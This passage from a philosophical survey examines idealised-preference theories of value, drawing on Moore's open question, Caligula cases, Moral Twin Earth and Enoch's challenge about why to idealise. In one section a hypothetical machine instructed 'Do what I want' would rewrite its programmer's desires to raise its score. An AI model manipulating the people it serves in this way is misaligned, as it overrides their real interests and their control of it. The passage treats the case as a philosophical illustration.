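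A defender could let information and imagination, but not beliefs about desirability, shape the ideal self's desires. This is closer to what Lewis does, but then nothing explains why different people's desires should agree. This account also leaves out how people usually change their minds about a question like Ana's. If she stops wanting the coat after thinking about the child, she will probably say that she came to see the coat as not worth a life, and it would be strange if this thought had played no part in the change.

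### Moore's open question

Lewis introduced his 1989 paper to its first audience, according to a witness whom Pigden quotes, as the work of the person Moore had warned them against. The warning comes in Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, where one of the definitions he rejects is that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. Pigden has traced this definition to a paper that Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge. Moore's argument against it, in Pigden's reconstruction, is short:

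1. Take any description X that contains no moral words. Every competent speaker can understand someone who doubts whether things that are X are good.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. If "good" meant the same as "X", there would be nothing to doubt.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as any such X.

Ana can understand the words and still wonder whether something she would want to want is good, which makes her question unlike asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore adds that, under Russell's definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire a thing means asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. He thinks we have nothing so complicated in mind.

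Step 2 is the weak point. If it were true, philosophical analysis would be pointless, because a correct analysis would tell competent speakers only what was already obvious to them. Moore spent much of his career analysing concepts, so he had reason to reject this result. People can use a word correctly for years without being able to say what rule they are following, so a correct analysis of "good" might surprise them, and it might be more complicated than anything they consciously think.

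Pigden accepts this reply but thinks the objection keeps some force. If some competent speakers find it clear that a thing could be X without being good, that is evidence against the analysis, though not proof. Martin Luther would have thought it ridiculous to look for the good in the desires of fallen human beings, however improved. The King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels* thinks people so contemptible that he would presumably agree, and neither he nor Luther seems to contradict himself.

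Lewis replies that such doubts are unconvincing until someone describes in detail something bad that fully imaginative people would want to want. Sub-ideal people value domination, but perhaps they would stop if they imagined being dominated. Pigden offers an example from science fiction, in which human beings are about to spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. Our extinction could then conceivably be a good thing, yet we would never want to want it, even in ideal conditions, because our attachment to our own survival is too deep.

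Lewis could say that the aliens who call our extinction good are talking about what the aliens themselves would want to want. But Pigden's readers are human, and if they can briefly take seriously the thought that our extinction would be good, they don't seem to be thinking that humans would come to want it. This is decent evidence that Lewis's formula isn't what people mean by "good", though it isn't decisive, because Pigden or his readers might be mistaken about what ideal humans would want.

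### Moral responses and colour perception

Pigden contrasts "good" with "yellow". When we learn the word "yellow", we also learn that yellow things look yellow in normal conditions, so nobody can sensibly wonder whether the things that look yellow to us in daylight are mostly some other colour. Dispositional theories of value often rely on a comparison between value and colour. On these theories, something is desirable if it would attract a suitably rational agent, much as something is yellow if it would look yellow to normal observers in good light.

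Jaffro thinks the comparison with colour fails because arguments can change moral responses but not colour responses. If someone takes a shirt out of the shop to see its colour in daylight, and it is red, but he still says it is green, then either his eyes are faulty or he is pretending. He can't have a *reason* for seeing it as green, and no argument would make it look green to him. But someone who judges an act desirable can change her mind when she hears an argument that it is unfair to a third person, without any defect or bad faith on her part.

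An obvious reply is that thinking through the arguments is one of the conditions for seeing values, as daylight is for seeing colours. Jaffro allows something like this for beauty, where criticism may refine a person's taste before she looks at the painting. In ethics, he says, weighing the arguments is part of the response itself. For example, someone might keep quiet about a neighbour's hideous garden dwarfs because the neighbour has a right to them, because he is easily hurt, or because criticising the dwarfs would lead to criticising the dog. Deciding to keep quiet involves weighing such reasons, not just registering a quality that silence has.

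This is a good objection to the comparison with colour, but a defender can give up the comparison. In 1989 Smith said that Lewis was right not to let his case depend on a close analogy with colours, though Jaffro points out that Smith later used the analogy himself in answering Simon Blackburn. The rest of the objection is harder for a desire-based account to answer. Weighing considerations and reaching a verdict looks much more like judging than wanting. Arguments don't usually make thirst or cravings go away. If the ideal self's desires do respond to argument, the most likely explanation is that the ideal self has beliefs about what is worth wanting.

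### The ideally coherent Caligula

If the ideal self has no such beliefs, it could want anything. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula understands what suffering is like and imagines it vividly, which is partly why he enjoys it, and his other desires are consistent with this one. Full information doesn't change what he wants, because he hasn't missed any facts.

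If we define what is good relative to Caligula by his own ideal desires, then torture is good relative to him. Lewis's use of "we" partly avoids this problem. If the word covers only the speaker and people like the speaker, Ana can truly say that torture is not a value, because people like her wouldn't want to want it. If the definition also refers to how we actually are, torture wouldn't become good even if a drug turned everyone into Caligula. But Caligula would also be speaking truly when he calls torture a value, since his "we" includes only other Caligulas, and so he and Ana wouldn't be disagreeing.

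Caligula is a worse problem for Smith's 1994 account, which requires the desires of all possible fully rational beings to converge. One coherent Caligula, even a merely possible one, would prevent convergence on wanting children to live, and Ana would then have no reason of Smith's kind to save anyone. Smith can avoid this only if Caligula is irrational in some way. We could make him irrational by including concern for others in the definition of "fully rational", but then, as Jaffro observes, the claim that rational people are moved by their moral judgements would mean only that we would be moved if we were moral.

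Street accepts, as her constructivism implies, that if Caligula's outlook is coherent, he has most reason to torture people. She tries to make this less shocking by asking us to imagine such a person in detail. Actual cruel people usually also want affection or respect and reason badly about how to get it, so they have reasons to stop that they fail to notice. A being with none of these inconsistencies would be so unlike anyone we have met that we might not trust our first reaction to him. She has a point, since our certainty that a murderer has reason to stop may be based on murderers whose outlooks are far from coherent. But Kantymir's objection about the random killer still applies, because Ana wouldn't take back her judgement that Caligula's torturing is wrong even if he proved his outlook coherent.

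### Smith's second attempt

Smith now bases his case for convergence on what it is to be an agent rather than on ethical argument. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for what counts as a good one. A good parasite, for instance, is one that gets its food successfully from its host, whatever we think of parasites. An agent forms beliefs and acts on them to satisfy its desires, and Smith ranks agents by how well and how *robustly* they do what they have reason to do. An agent does this robustly if it would still succeed in other circumstances.

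If an agent's reasons depend only on its own desires, made informed and coherent, its success is fragile. Getting what it wants today may require it to ruin its chance of getting what it wants next year, and other agents may get in its way. Smith argues that a better theory would count an agent as open to criticism unless it has two further desires. One is that all agents have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, except where their success would itself require interference. Ideal agents would live among other ideal agents, so everyone's success would be more secure. Even if one of them lost the desire not to interfere, it could still recognise that it had reason not to, and use self-control to hold back.

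On this theory Caligula isn't an ideal agent, because he lacks both desires. R is still a desire, so Moore's regress doesn't return. Ana's informed self would want the child helped, since a dead child has no capacities. But Smith requires only that the two desires be "suitably strong", and the ideal agent has to balance them against its other desires. So the theory gives Ana a reason to donate but doesn't settle whether that reason outweighs any reason she has to choose the coat.

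The step from robustness to reasons needs the most defence. Even if agents in general succeed more reliably when they all want to help each other, Caligula can ask why this gives *him* a reason to help. Smith answers that a theory on which Caligula has such a reason describes a better agent. But a parasite that spared its host's feelings wouldn't be a better parasite, and Caligula may be very successful at satisfying his desires, at least while he is emperor. Smith would point out that his luck could change. That seems to give Caligula a reason to keep a strong guard, but it is harder to see how it shows that he ought to care about his victims.

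### Belief or desire

An idealised-preference account of rightness therefore faces a dilemma. If R is a belief that something is right, the definition may be circular unless moral beliefs get their content from somewhere else. If R is a desire, the definition isn't circular, but it may define something other than rightness. Ana asked whether she may buy the coat. She learns what a better-informed woman would want, but she can reasonably ask whether that woman is right to want it.

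Attempts to make the desire more relevant to Ana's question tend to make it more like a belief. If informed Ana's desires respond to arguments about what is worth wanting, her verdict has some claim to answer the question, but that seems to be because she has judged what is worth wanting. If they are only the desires that remain after she has been informed and has imagined things vividly, they might be like Caligula's. The objection that the account changes the subject is much weaker when the question is what Ana values or what is good for her, since both plausibly have a lot to do with what she wants.

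One attitude might be both a belief and a desire. *Desire Beyond Belief* describes opponents of Hume who hold that believing a thing is good requires wanting it, or that wanting it requires believing it is good. Lewis stated a precise version of the idea, the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*. As *Desire Expectation Invariance* puts it, a rational person desires a thing exactly to the degree that she believes it is good. Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice.

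A small case shows the conflict. Suppose Ana thinks it 50 per cent likely that she will give the money and 50 per cent likely that giving it is good, and treats these as independent. That makes four equally likely possibilities. She then learns that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three possibilities. Giving is good in two of them, so by the thesis she should desire to give with strength 2/3. Next she becomes certain that she will give. Giving is good in one of the two remaining possibilities, so her desire should fall to 1/2. But in the theory Lewis assumed, how much she desires to give already depends only on how good things would be if she gave, so becoming certain that she will give can't change it.

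*Desire Expectation Invariance* considers the thesis without this last assumption. Versions with only two levels of goodness, good and not good, still fail. Versions that match desire to *expected* goodness, with many levels, are consistent, provided that the content of claims about value isn't fixed. So Lewis's argument doesn't show that desires can never match beliefs about goodness. But if an attitude is partly a belief that giving is good, that belief still has to be about something. If we define it as being about informed Ana's attitude of the same kind, the definition is circular again.

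## The reply that what a belief says differs from what makes it true

For thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen, people believed that their wells held water. Such a belief was true if the well held H2O, but it wasn't a belief about hydrogen and oxygen. The *content* of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case, and its *truth-maker* is the fact that makes it true, which can involve things the believer has never thought of.

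A defender of idealised preferences can say the same about Ana. Her belief that giving the money is right is about the money and the child, but a fact about what informed Ana would want, or would judge right, makes it true. Ana can hold this belief without having heard of informed selves, just as a thirsty farmer can have beliefs about water without having heard of molecules.

This reply rejects the supposition at the start of Moore's regress, that what Ana believes is merely that somebody believes the act right. Without that supposition, we can't replace the words "giving is right" in a report of her belief with a statement of what makes the belief true. A farmer in 1500 believed that his well held water, but we can't conclude that he believed it held H2O. Similarly, we can't conclude from Ana's belief that giving is right that she believes anything about informed Ana. So the regress never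 starts, whether the ideal self's attitude is a belief or a desire.

The reply also helps with the eight consistent answers. The definition left them all open because it gave the ideal self only her own verdict to reason from. If moral beliefs have content of their own, informed Ana can reach a verdict by thinking about the child's illness and the price of the treatment, and we can then apply the definition to that verdict.

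The reply still leaves open what content moral beliefs have. The belief that the coat is permissible and the belief that it is forbidden are both about the coat, so their contents must differ in some other way. Before chemistry, people could identify water by pointing to samples, and they knew it as the stuff that falls as rain and quenches thirst. A defender of the reply needs a comparable way to identify what "right" refers to. It can't rely on facts about the ideal self, because the reply works only if those facts aren't part of the content.

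If R is a moral belief, informed Ana is still in the position of Hart's scorer. A chemist who learns that water is H2O can use this to test whether a liquid is water, but informed Ana can't use the theory to test whether an act is right. This isn't a contradiction, but it is strange that a true theory of what makes acts right would be useless to the person best placed to judge them.

Finally, the reply weakens Smith's explanation of why moral judgements motivate people. He argued that Ana's attitudes fit together badly if she believes that her rational self would want her to give but has no desire to give. That argument requires her belief to be about what her rational self would want, not just to be made true by it. Similarly, a man who is determined never to touch H2O but happily drinks water isn't incoherent if he doesn't know that water is H2O.

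### Goodness as a discovery

One way to develop the reply is to treat the claim that goodness is a certain ideal response as a discovery, not something that follows from the meaning of "good". Moore's open question doesn't rule this out, because competent speakers could once doubt whether water was H2O even though their word "water" already referred to H2O. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, uses Moore's own example to argue that we might discover that being good is being what we desire to desire, although the two phrases differ in meaning.

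Hilary Putnam showed how a word can pick out something its users can't describe. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical structure, XYZ. People there call this liquid "water" and describe it exactly as we describe ours. But their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because each word refers to the kind of liquid its users have been drinking and washing in. So if a visitor from Twin Earth says "water is XYZ" and our chemists say "water is H2O", they aren't contradicting each other.

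Richard Boyd extended this idea to moral words. On his theory, as Horgan and Timmons report in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), a word refers to a kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. Boyd says the kind then *regulates* the use of the word. Suppose people call duelling good, but after fighting duels and burying friends they understand better what a duel is, no longer desire to desire one, and stop calling duelling good. If experience keeps correcting their use of "good" in this way, the word may refer to what they would desire to desire, even though none of them has thought of that formula.

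This explains how people with very different moral beliefs can be talking about the same thing, and how we can keep talking about it when our own beliefs change. It also weakens Pigden's case against Lewis. Pigden's readers could conceive that our extinction would be good even though we would never want to want it. On this view, they may be like the many people who could conceive that water was an element.

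But a discovery needs evidence. Chemists could show what water is made of by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen. To show that ideal desires regulate the word "good", someone would have to rule out other explanations of how its use has changed. For example, people may have stopped praising duels because governments began to hang the survivors. The evidence might also show that no single property regulates the word. "Phlogiston", the supposed substance that burning releases, turned out to refer to nothing, and Sayre-McCord notes that on this approach "good" could too.

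### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth to argue against Boyd. People on their Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "good" much as we do, to recommend acts and to praise and blame each other, but a different property regulates how they use these words. The property that regulates our use fits a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. Theirs fits a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

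In the 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons tell a similar story about humans and Martians that bears more directly on idealised preferences. If humans carried out wide reflective equilibrium ideally well, they would all accept the consequentialist theory. If Martians did so, they would all accept the deontological one. (Horgan and Timmons don't believe for a moment that humans would agree, but they grant it for the sake of argument.)

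Suppose ideal human reflection ends with the view that Ana must give the money away, and ideal Martian reflection ends with the view that she may spend what she has honestly earned. Ana tells a Martian visitor that buying the coat would be wrong, and the visitor says it wouldn't. If "wrong" works like "water", each planet's word refers to whatever regulates its use there, so both speakers are correct and neither contradicts the other. Yet they seem to disagree. Humans and Martians who lived together would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about what to do. Horgan and Timmons call a theory *chauvinistic* if it ties a word's meaning so tightly to one group's use of it that real disagreements turn into misunderstandings.

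They don't think we need Martians for this. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who held that government spending on welfare, including public schools, is morally impermissible. Putnam thought this badly wrong. Both men had considered the matter carefully, and more reflection seems unlikely to have brought them to agree. If each man's ideal reflection fixed what he meant by "wrong", they weren't disagreeing.

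A defender could try to fix the meaning of "wrong" by what both sides accept, but Horgan and Timmons argue that these shared assumptions are too weak. They include truisms, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong, and perhaps vague principles, such as that right acts have something to do with human flourishing or with equal concern and respect. Many incompatible moral theories fit all of these, so this approach would avoid chauvinism only by leaving "wrong" without a definite reference.

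The argument applies beyond Boyd's theory. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, says it is also a problem for dispositional theories of value. Sean Holland extended it to theories that compare moral properties with colours, although *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that the extension depends on the kind of theory he attacked.

Several philosophers have defended Boyd's approach. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the Twin Earth objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. For a word to refer to a property, the property must cause people to use the word, and what they say must also tend towards the truth about that property. So we can't stipulate what Martian words refer to without asking what Martians are learning about. This is a fair point about Boyd, but it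 is less helpful to someone who thinks that ideal reflection determines moral truth, since the Martians would then be learning about the results of Martian reflection.

Other critics accept that the two groups don't disagree. They say we think otherwise because we overlook details of the story or because our knowledge is limited, and *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends the argument against these critics. They could add that Ana and the visitor still want different things done with the money, but two bidders at an auction also want different things done with a painting, and neither thinks the other has said anything false.

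Sayre-McCord's more interesting answer is that moral words refer to *moral* kinds, and that we look to the best moral theory, not to science, to say which acts or institutions belong together. With "water", we let chemists decide which likenesses between liquids matter, since two liquids may both be drinkable but differ in their chemistry. Rawlsians, utilitarians and egalitarians judge institutions by different features, but we still take them all to be talking about justice, because we think that examples of justice have shaped how each of them uses the word. If a community applied "justice" only to whatever its existing rules required, and those rules were far from just, we would think it was talking about social approval.

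This lets Ana and the visitor disagree, but now only the best moral theory could establish that goodness is the object of an ideal desire. A defender of an idealised-preference account therefore has to argue on moral grounds that what ideal people would want is good. We also need to know what makes a moral theory the best one. If the best theory is the one people would accept after ideal reflection, humans and Martians each have their own, and the original problem returns. If it is best for some other reason, ideal reflection at most tracks what is right.

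Moral Twin Earth therefore seems to be a reason to be much less confident in the discovered identity as an account of rightness. It doesn't undermine an account of what Ana values, because nobody expects "what Ana values" and "what the visitor values" to refer to the same things.

### Fixing "right" by present standards

*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes a response-dependent account of wrongness as one that identifies wrongness with a disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions. One worry is that wrongness would then change whenever the responses did. According to *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, such a view likely allows that kicking dogs would be morally required if people had different emotions.

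The usual remedy is to let our present responses fix what "right" refers to, and then to keep that reference when we talk about other possible situations. Suppose we similarly use the length of a certain metal bar to fix what "metre" refers to. If somebody had heated the bar, it would have been longer than a metre, but the road to Paris would still have been the same number of metres long. We use the bar to pick out a length, and we can then talk about that length without talking about the bar.

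Now imagine a pill that makes everyone delight in cruelty, even on full reflection. We can compare two definitions:

> *Varying*: X is right in a situation if and only if the people in that situation, when idealised, would favour X.

> *Fixed*: X is right in a situation if and only if we, as we actually are now, would favour X for that situation when idealised.

Under the varying definition, cruelty becomes right once people have taken the pill, but under the fixed definition it stays wrong, as it did when Lewis's definition referred to how we actually are. Yet pill-takers who use the fixed definition to call cruelty right speak truly, as Caligula does, so they and we are in the same position as the humans and the Martians.

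The comparison with water also fails if our actual responses differ from what we had assumed. If chemists announced that the liquid in our rivers had been XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. But very few of us would conclude that we ought to kick dogs if psychologists announced that the idealised versions of our actual selves approve of it. We would suspect something had gone wrong with the idealisation. This suggests that when we call an act right, we aren't using our ideal responses in quite the way we use samples of water.

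### Yudkowsky's two calculators

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, fixes "right" by a person's present standards and also claims that moral beliefs aren't about the believer. He was answering the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and used an imaginary machine to explain why.

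A programmer gives the machine the instruction "Do what I want". Suppose that in practice it scores outcomes like this:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

If the programmer weakly wants X, and X is hard to get, the machine does best by altering him so that he strongly wants Y, such as iron atoms, and then producing as much Y as it can. Forbidding it to alter him won't work, because even talking to someone alters him. Forbidding particular methods gives it a motive to look for others.

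People don't judge futures in this way. If they did, they would be glad if someone made them want something easy to get. Yudkowsky concludes that the instruction misdescribes what the programmer cares about. One commenter replied with a simple repair: define the programmer's values by facts from before anyone switched the machine on. That removes the motive to alter him. It is also close to Yudkowsky's proposal about "right", since it fixes the standard in advance, though someone still has to work out what the standard was.

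He illustrates the mistake with two calculators. The first is built to work out what 2 + 3 is when someone presses "2", "+" and "3", and the second is built to work out what it will itself display. The first is correct only if it displays 5, but the second is correct whatever it displays, so nothing determines which number it should display. The second calculator is in the same position as an ideal self who believes that an act is right if and only if she will believe it right.

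Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator. They ask what will save their friends, how everyone can have more fun, how people can get more control over their own lives, and perhaps a thousand other things. "Right" is a name for this whole question. Nobody can write the question out in full, just as the first calculator can't print a diagram of its own circuits, but people can still ask it.

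In an earlier post, *The Meaning of Right*, he explains this in terms of functions. We could treat "sexy" as a function that takes a person and an object and applies that person's taste to the object. Or we could fix one person's taste and have a function that takes only the object. He treats "right" in the second way. So if someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people, killing them still isn't right, because the function's output depends on whether anyone died, not on his altered brain.

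This gives moral beliefs the kind of content that the water reply left out. When Ana believes that giving is right, she believes that it does well by a long list of considerations, most of which concern the child and other people. Facts about her explain why "right" refers to that list and not another, but those facts aren't on the list.

It also gives him an answer to Moore. He suggests that asking why happiness is good feels strange because happiness is part of what "good" stands for, so it is like asking why 4 = 4. Someone can doubt whether the full list is good because she can't write it out and see that it is the list she has been using. Like the earlier replies to Moore, this shows that the question can be open even if the identity holds, but not that it does hold.

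### Whether present standards fix anything

However, the fixed question includes more than Ana's current opinions. *The Meaning of Right* adds the moral arguments that would sway a person if he heard them, so that his present values approximate the ones he would have after hearing them all, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". In the comments, Ord asked how this applies to a hypothetical Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

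Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that "should" refers to what she would value once we had extrapolated it. This is much closer to Ord's summary than Yudkowsky's first reply suggested. On this account, whether Mary should share her lunch depends on what would persuade her. The main difference from Ord's summary is that her current responsiveness fixes the answer, so nobody can change what she should do by changing her.

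"Arguments that would sway her" could mean any argument that would in fact change Mary's mind. In that case, a fallacy that always fools her would help to determine what she should do, and she would be uncomfortably like the second calculator. The phrase could also mean arguments that are good by her own standards, such as that her pleasure is no different in kind from other people's. Her question would then still be about pleasure and people, but we would need to know what her standards of argument are. Yudkowsky seems to want the second reading, since he counts learning a fact as a proper way to change one's values and taking a drug as an improper one.

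He saw that the standards can't come from the extrapolation itself. If we define Mary's extrapolated values as whatever they should be by their own standards, we get a procedure that "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything". Moore's regress is the procedure that never halts, and the eight consistent answers show how a definition can permit any output. To avoid both problems, the extrapolation has to start from Mary's present standards and take each step by rules already in place.

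This avoids the circle, but the present standards may not determine where the steps lead. Ord described a person who would approve of a first change to her values and, after it, of a second, but who would now reject the final result. He asked whether two good changes can make a bad one. Yudkowsky conceded that people who hear the same things in different orders might end in "distinct attractors", or different stable sets of values. Ana could hear ten arguments in 3,628,800 different orders. If she would end up against the coat in most of those orders and in favour of it in the rest, her present standards don't determine which outcome fixes what "right" refers to.

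For an AI, he suggested considering all the orders together and seeing how far their results agree. He wasn't much worried about order in ordinary human argument. A similar attitude seems reasonable for a theory of meaning, up to a point. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but some people are definitely tall. Presumably Ana would condemn letting the child in the pond drown whichever argument she heard first, and her standards give "right" enough content for that belief to be true.

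The coat case is harder for this reply. In the earlier calculation, Ana's verdict changed with k, the penalty she attaches to an extra principle. If nothing about her now settles how much she cares about simplicity, then using her present standards to fix what "right" refers to does not determine k. The reply can protect her moral beliefs from the regress and still leave her belief about the coat neither true nor false.

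### Explaining value and response together

All these versions try to explain values by starting from responses. David Wiggins and John McDowell think that neither values nor responses come first. For example, a thing is funny if it merits amusement, but we can't say what amusement is without mentioning the funny, because amusement is the response of finding something funny. Laughter alone isn't enough, since a man who laughs during a joke only because someone is tickling him isn't amused by the joke.

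This is circular, but Wiggins thinks we can still learn from it. We can't understand the funny apart from a human response, and that response is open to criticism, since we can laugh at what isn't funny. We learn about the funny and our response to it together, by hearing jokes, discussing them and sometimes changing our minds. The formula wouldn't help someone find out which jokes are funny, but examples and people with a good sense of humour would.

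Applied to Ana, the view is roughly that giving is right if and only if it merits a certain kind of approval, where approving of an act in this way involves finding it right. If this were a definition, Moore could replace "right" with "merits approval", find "right" again in the explanation of "approval", and repeat the replacement for ever. Wiggins and McDowell don't offer it as a definition, so they needn't accept the first replacement. Ana's belief is that giving is right. She learnt to form such beliefs by arguing about cases, and the formula describes how they are connected with approval.

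*McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* distinguishes two views of value. On the first, to be valuable is to be disposed to elicit a certain response, and on the second, it is to merit that response. Torture delights Caligula however well informed he is, but it doesn't follow that torture merits delight, so on the second view he can be wrong about its value.

McDowell compared values with colours to answer J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would have to be very queer things, because merely knowing about them would have to motivate anyone. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, claims that on one interpretation the comparison vindicates realism about values but doesn't answer Mackie, and that on the other it answers him but puts realism at risk. The first interpretation ties values to the responses of people as they actually are, so a thing could be valuable in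 a world where nobody responds to it, and its value would motivate nobody there.

McDowell replies that a believer in objective values never had to deny this. He says it would be "crazy" to think that values must affect the desires of someone who is blind to them. The believer only has to explain how values affect people who can recognise them. This answers López de Sa's point, but it relies on a capacity to recognise values, which we can't describe fully without saying which things are valuable.

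For the same reason, the view gives little support to a definition of value by idealised preferences. The ideal self whose approval matters is the one who approves of what merits approval. She resembles the ideal proofreader, except that we have no dictionary to check her verdicts against, so we have to settle what she would say about the coat by arguing about the coat. Wiggins would probably not regard this as a defect. On his view, moral belief keeps its subject because he has given up trying to define that subject in other terms.

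### Wright's test

Crispin Wright agreed that a circular formula can be informative, but he thought we could still ask which side determines the other. Judgements made in the best conditions might *determine* which things have a property, or might only *reflect* it. He starts from a conditional:

> If conditions C hold, then A judges that X is P if and only if X is P.

This is more cautious than the schema for idealised preferences because it makes no claim about cases where the conditions don't hold. It therefore avoids the problem that led Railton to the advice model, which is that becoming fully informed changes what a person has use for.

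Wright holds that A's judgements determine which things are P only if the conditional passes four tests:

1. We can know that it is true by reflection alone, without gathering evidence.
2. We can describe C in a substantial way, and not just as "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. Whether C holds doesn't depend on which things are P.
4. There is no better explanation of why the conditional is true in which the judgements play no determining role.

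Colour does fairly well. Pigden's point about "yellow" suggests that colour passes the first test, and we can describe normal eyesight and good daylight without first deciding which things are red. But shape fails the third test, because the conditions for judging shape include a fact about shape. To judge a statue's shape properly, you have to look at it from several sides, and this only works if the statue keeps the same shape while you walk round it.

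Rightness has trouble meeting Wright's test whichever conditions we choose. If C consists of information, imagination and coherence, we can describe it without deciding what is right, but reflection alone doesn't assure us that the judge is correct, because she might be a coherent Caligula. If we add that she must be morally sensitive, or free from moral blind spots, the conditional is much harder to doubt, but whether she is morally sensitive depends partly on what is right. Wright took this to be an important difference between moral qualities and colours. By his test, even the best moral judgements seem to reflect what is right without determining it.

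What Ana *values* has a better chance. Caligula's considered judgements are good evidence of what Caligula values, so we needn't require moral sensitivity, and the first three tests are easier to pass. The obstacle is now the fourth test. Informed Ana's judgements may match Ana's values only because Ana already had those values and better information helped her notice them. That plausibly explains her certainty about the child in the pond. It is a less plausible explanation for the coat if her present attitudes leave k open, because she would then have had no settled value to notice.

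## Why idealise at all, and who chooses the idealisation

If informed Ana's judgements only reflect what Ana already values, she should be informed because information makes her judgements more reliable. On an idealised-preference account, the ideal self's responses instead constitute value, so it is harder to see why they have to be ideal. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that most defenders of these accounts can't explain this.

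### Enoch's challenge

His argument starts from ordinary procedures that we try to improve:

1. We normally idealise a procedure because it detects something and can get it wrong. A watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time, and someone who sees two towers from a bad angle may take the shorter one for the taller. So we change the battery, or look from somewhere else.
2. In both cases there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the procedure, and the improvement makes us more likely to reach it.
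3. Suppose instead that the watch's reading *made* it that time. Then any reading would be right, and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate.
4. On an idealised-preference account, the response makes things good, much as the reading in step 3 makes it a certain time.
5. So defenders of such an account can't say that we idealise the response to make it more accurate about value. They need a different reason.

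Enoch asks why Ana's ideal desires should make things good for her when her present desires don't. A defender might answer that her present desires can be wrong because her ideal desires make things good for her, but this assumes what Enoch is asking the defender to justify.

One possible reason to idealise is that it gives the right results. Accounts based on actual desires have trouble with the person who has never tasted pineapple, and idealised accounts don't. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised accounts always get the right results, but points out that many theories could fit the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also thinks that the ideas behind these accounts favour actual desires. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to be something that suits or engages that person, and this seems to mean the person as he is, not an adviser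 with unlimited knowledge. Defenders therefore face a dilemma, because they have a rationale for relying on actual desires, which give implausible results, but none for relying on ideal desires, which give better ones.

Lewis suggested that our own practice gives us a reason to idealise. When we aren't sure whether something would be good, we try to imagine it more fully, and we then trust our reactions more. Enoch thinks this practice supports his own view, because the best explanation of it is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, that a fuller picture helps them detect values that exist independently of their reactions.

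He makes one exception, for someone who holds that ordinary thought about value is confused and proposes a revised notion of value that keeps most of the practice without the belief in independent values. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their accounts in roughly this spirit, so the exception covers several of the best-known idealisers. It is less helpful against Moore, because a revised notion is a proposal about what Ana could mean by "good" from now on, and it leaves open what she already believes when she thinks that the child's recovery would be good.

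### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason to idealise. Suppose we want to know which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have him cleanse his palate between tastes, check that he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. We could design all this without any idea which flavour he would like best. The precautions give him an accurate impression of what each flavour is like to eat, and what a flavour is like to eat is not a fact about what he ought to prefer.

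According to Sobel, full information does the same for larger choices. A woman who longs to marry her incompatible sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage she wants. Sobel admits that she does want to marry him in the ordinary sense, but her desire doesn't respond to what the marriage would be like, and in that sense it isn't really for that marriage. If wanting something is what makes it good for her, it seems natural to count the desires that best respond to what their objects are like, and this doesn't require anyone to know in advance which things are good.

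Sobel also denies that idealisation cuts people off from their own good. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if he tried it already has a perfectly good connection with it. It would be very odd for a visitor to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because the desires she would form from their answers seemed alien to her.

Enoch's challenge also applies to views that count only some actual desires, such as those for things wanted for their own sake. Sobel infers that the only account for which Enoch would not require a reason is one that counts *every* actual desire, including those a person disowns, such as an addict's craving. That is a strange way to connect people with their good. Enoch allowed that better results would be reason enough to idealise if the ideas behind desire-based accounts were neutral between actual and ideal desires. So Sobel needs to show only that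 those ideas don't favour actual desires, and for well-being he seems to have shown at least that.

Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem of privileging some responses over others remained. Kauppinen objects in *Fittingness and Idealization* that Sobel's reason covers at most one part of an account of well-being, and has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value. Ana's case supports this objection. She knows exactly what the coat is like, so her desire for it is already for the real coat. Sobel could say that her preference also concerns the child, whom she hasn't pictured clearly. This would justify giving her vivid information about the child, but not making her impartial or telling her how to reconcile her judgements about the pond, the coat and distance.

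### Other reasons to idealise

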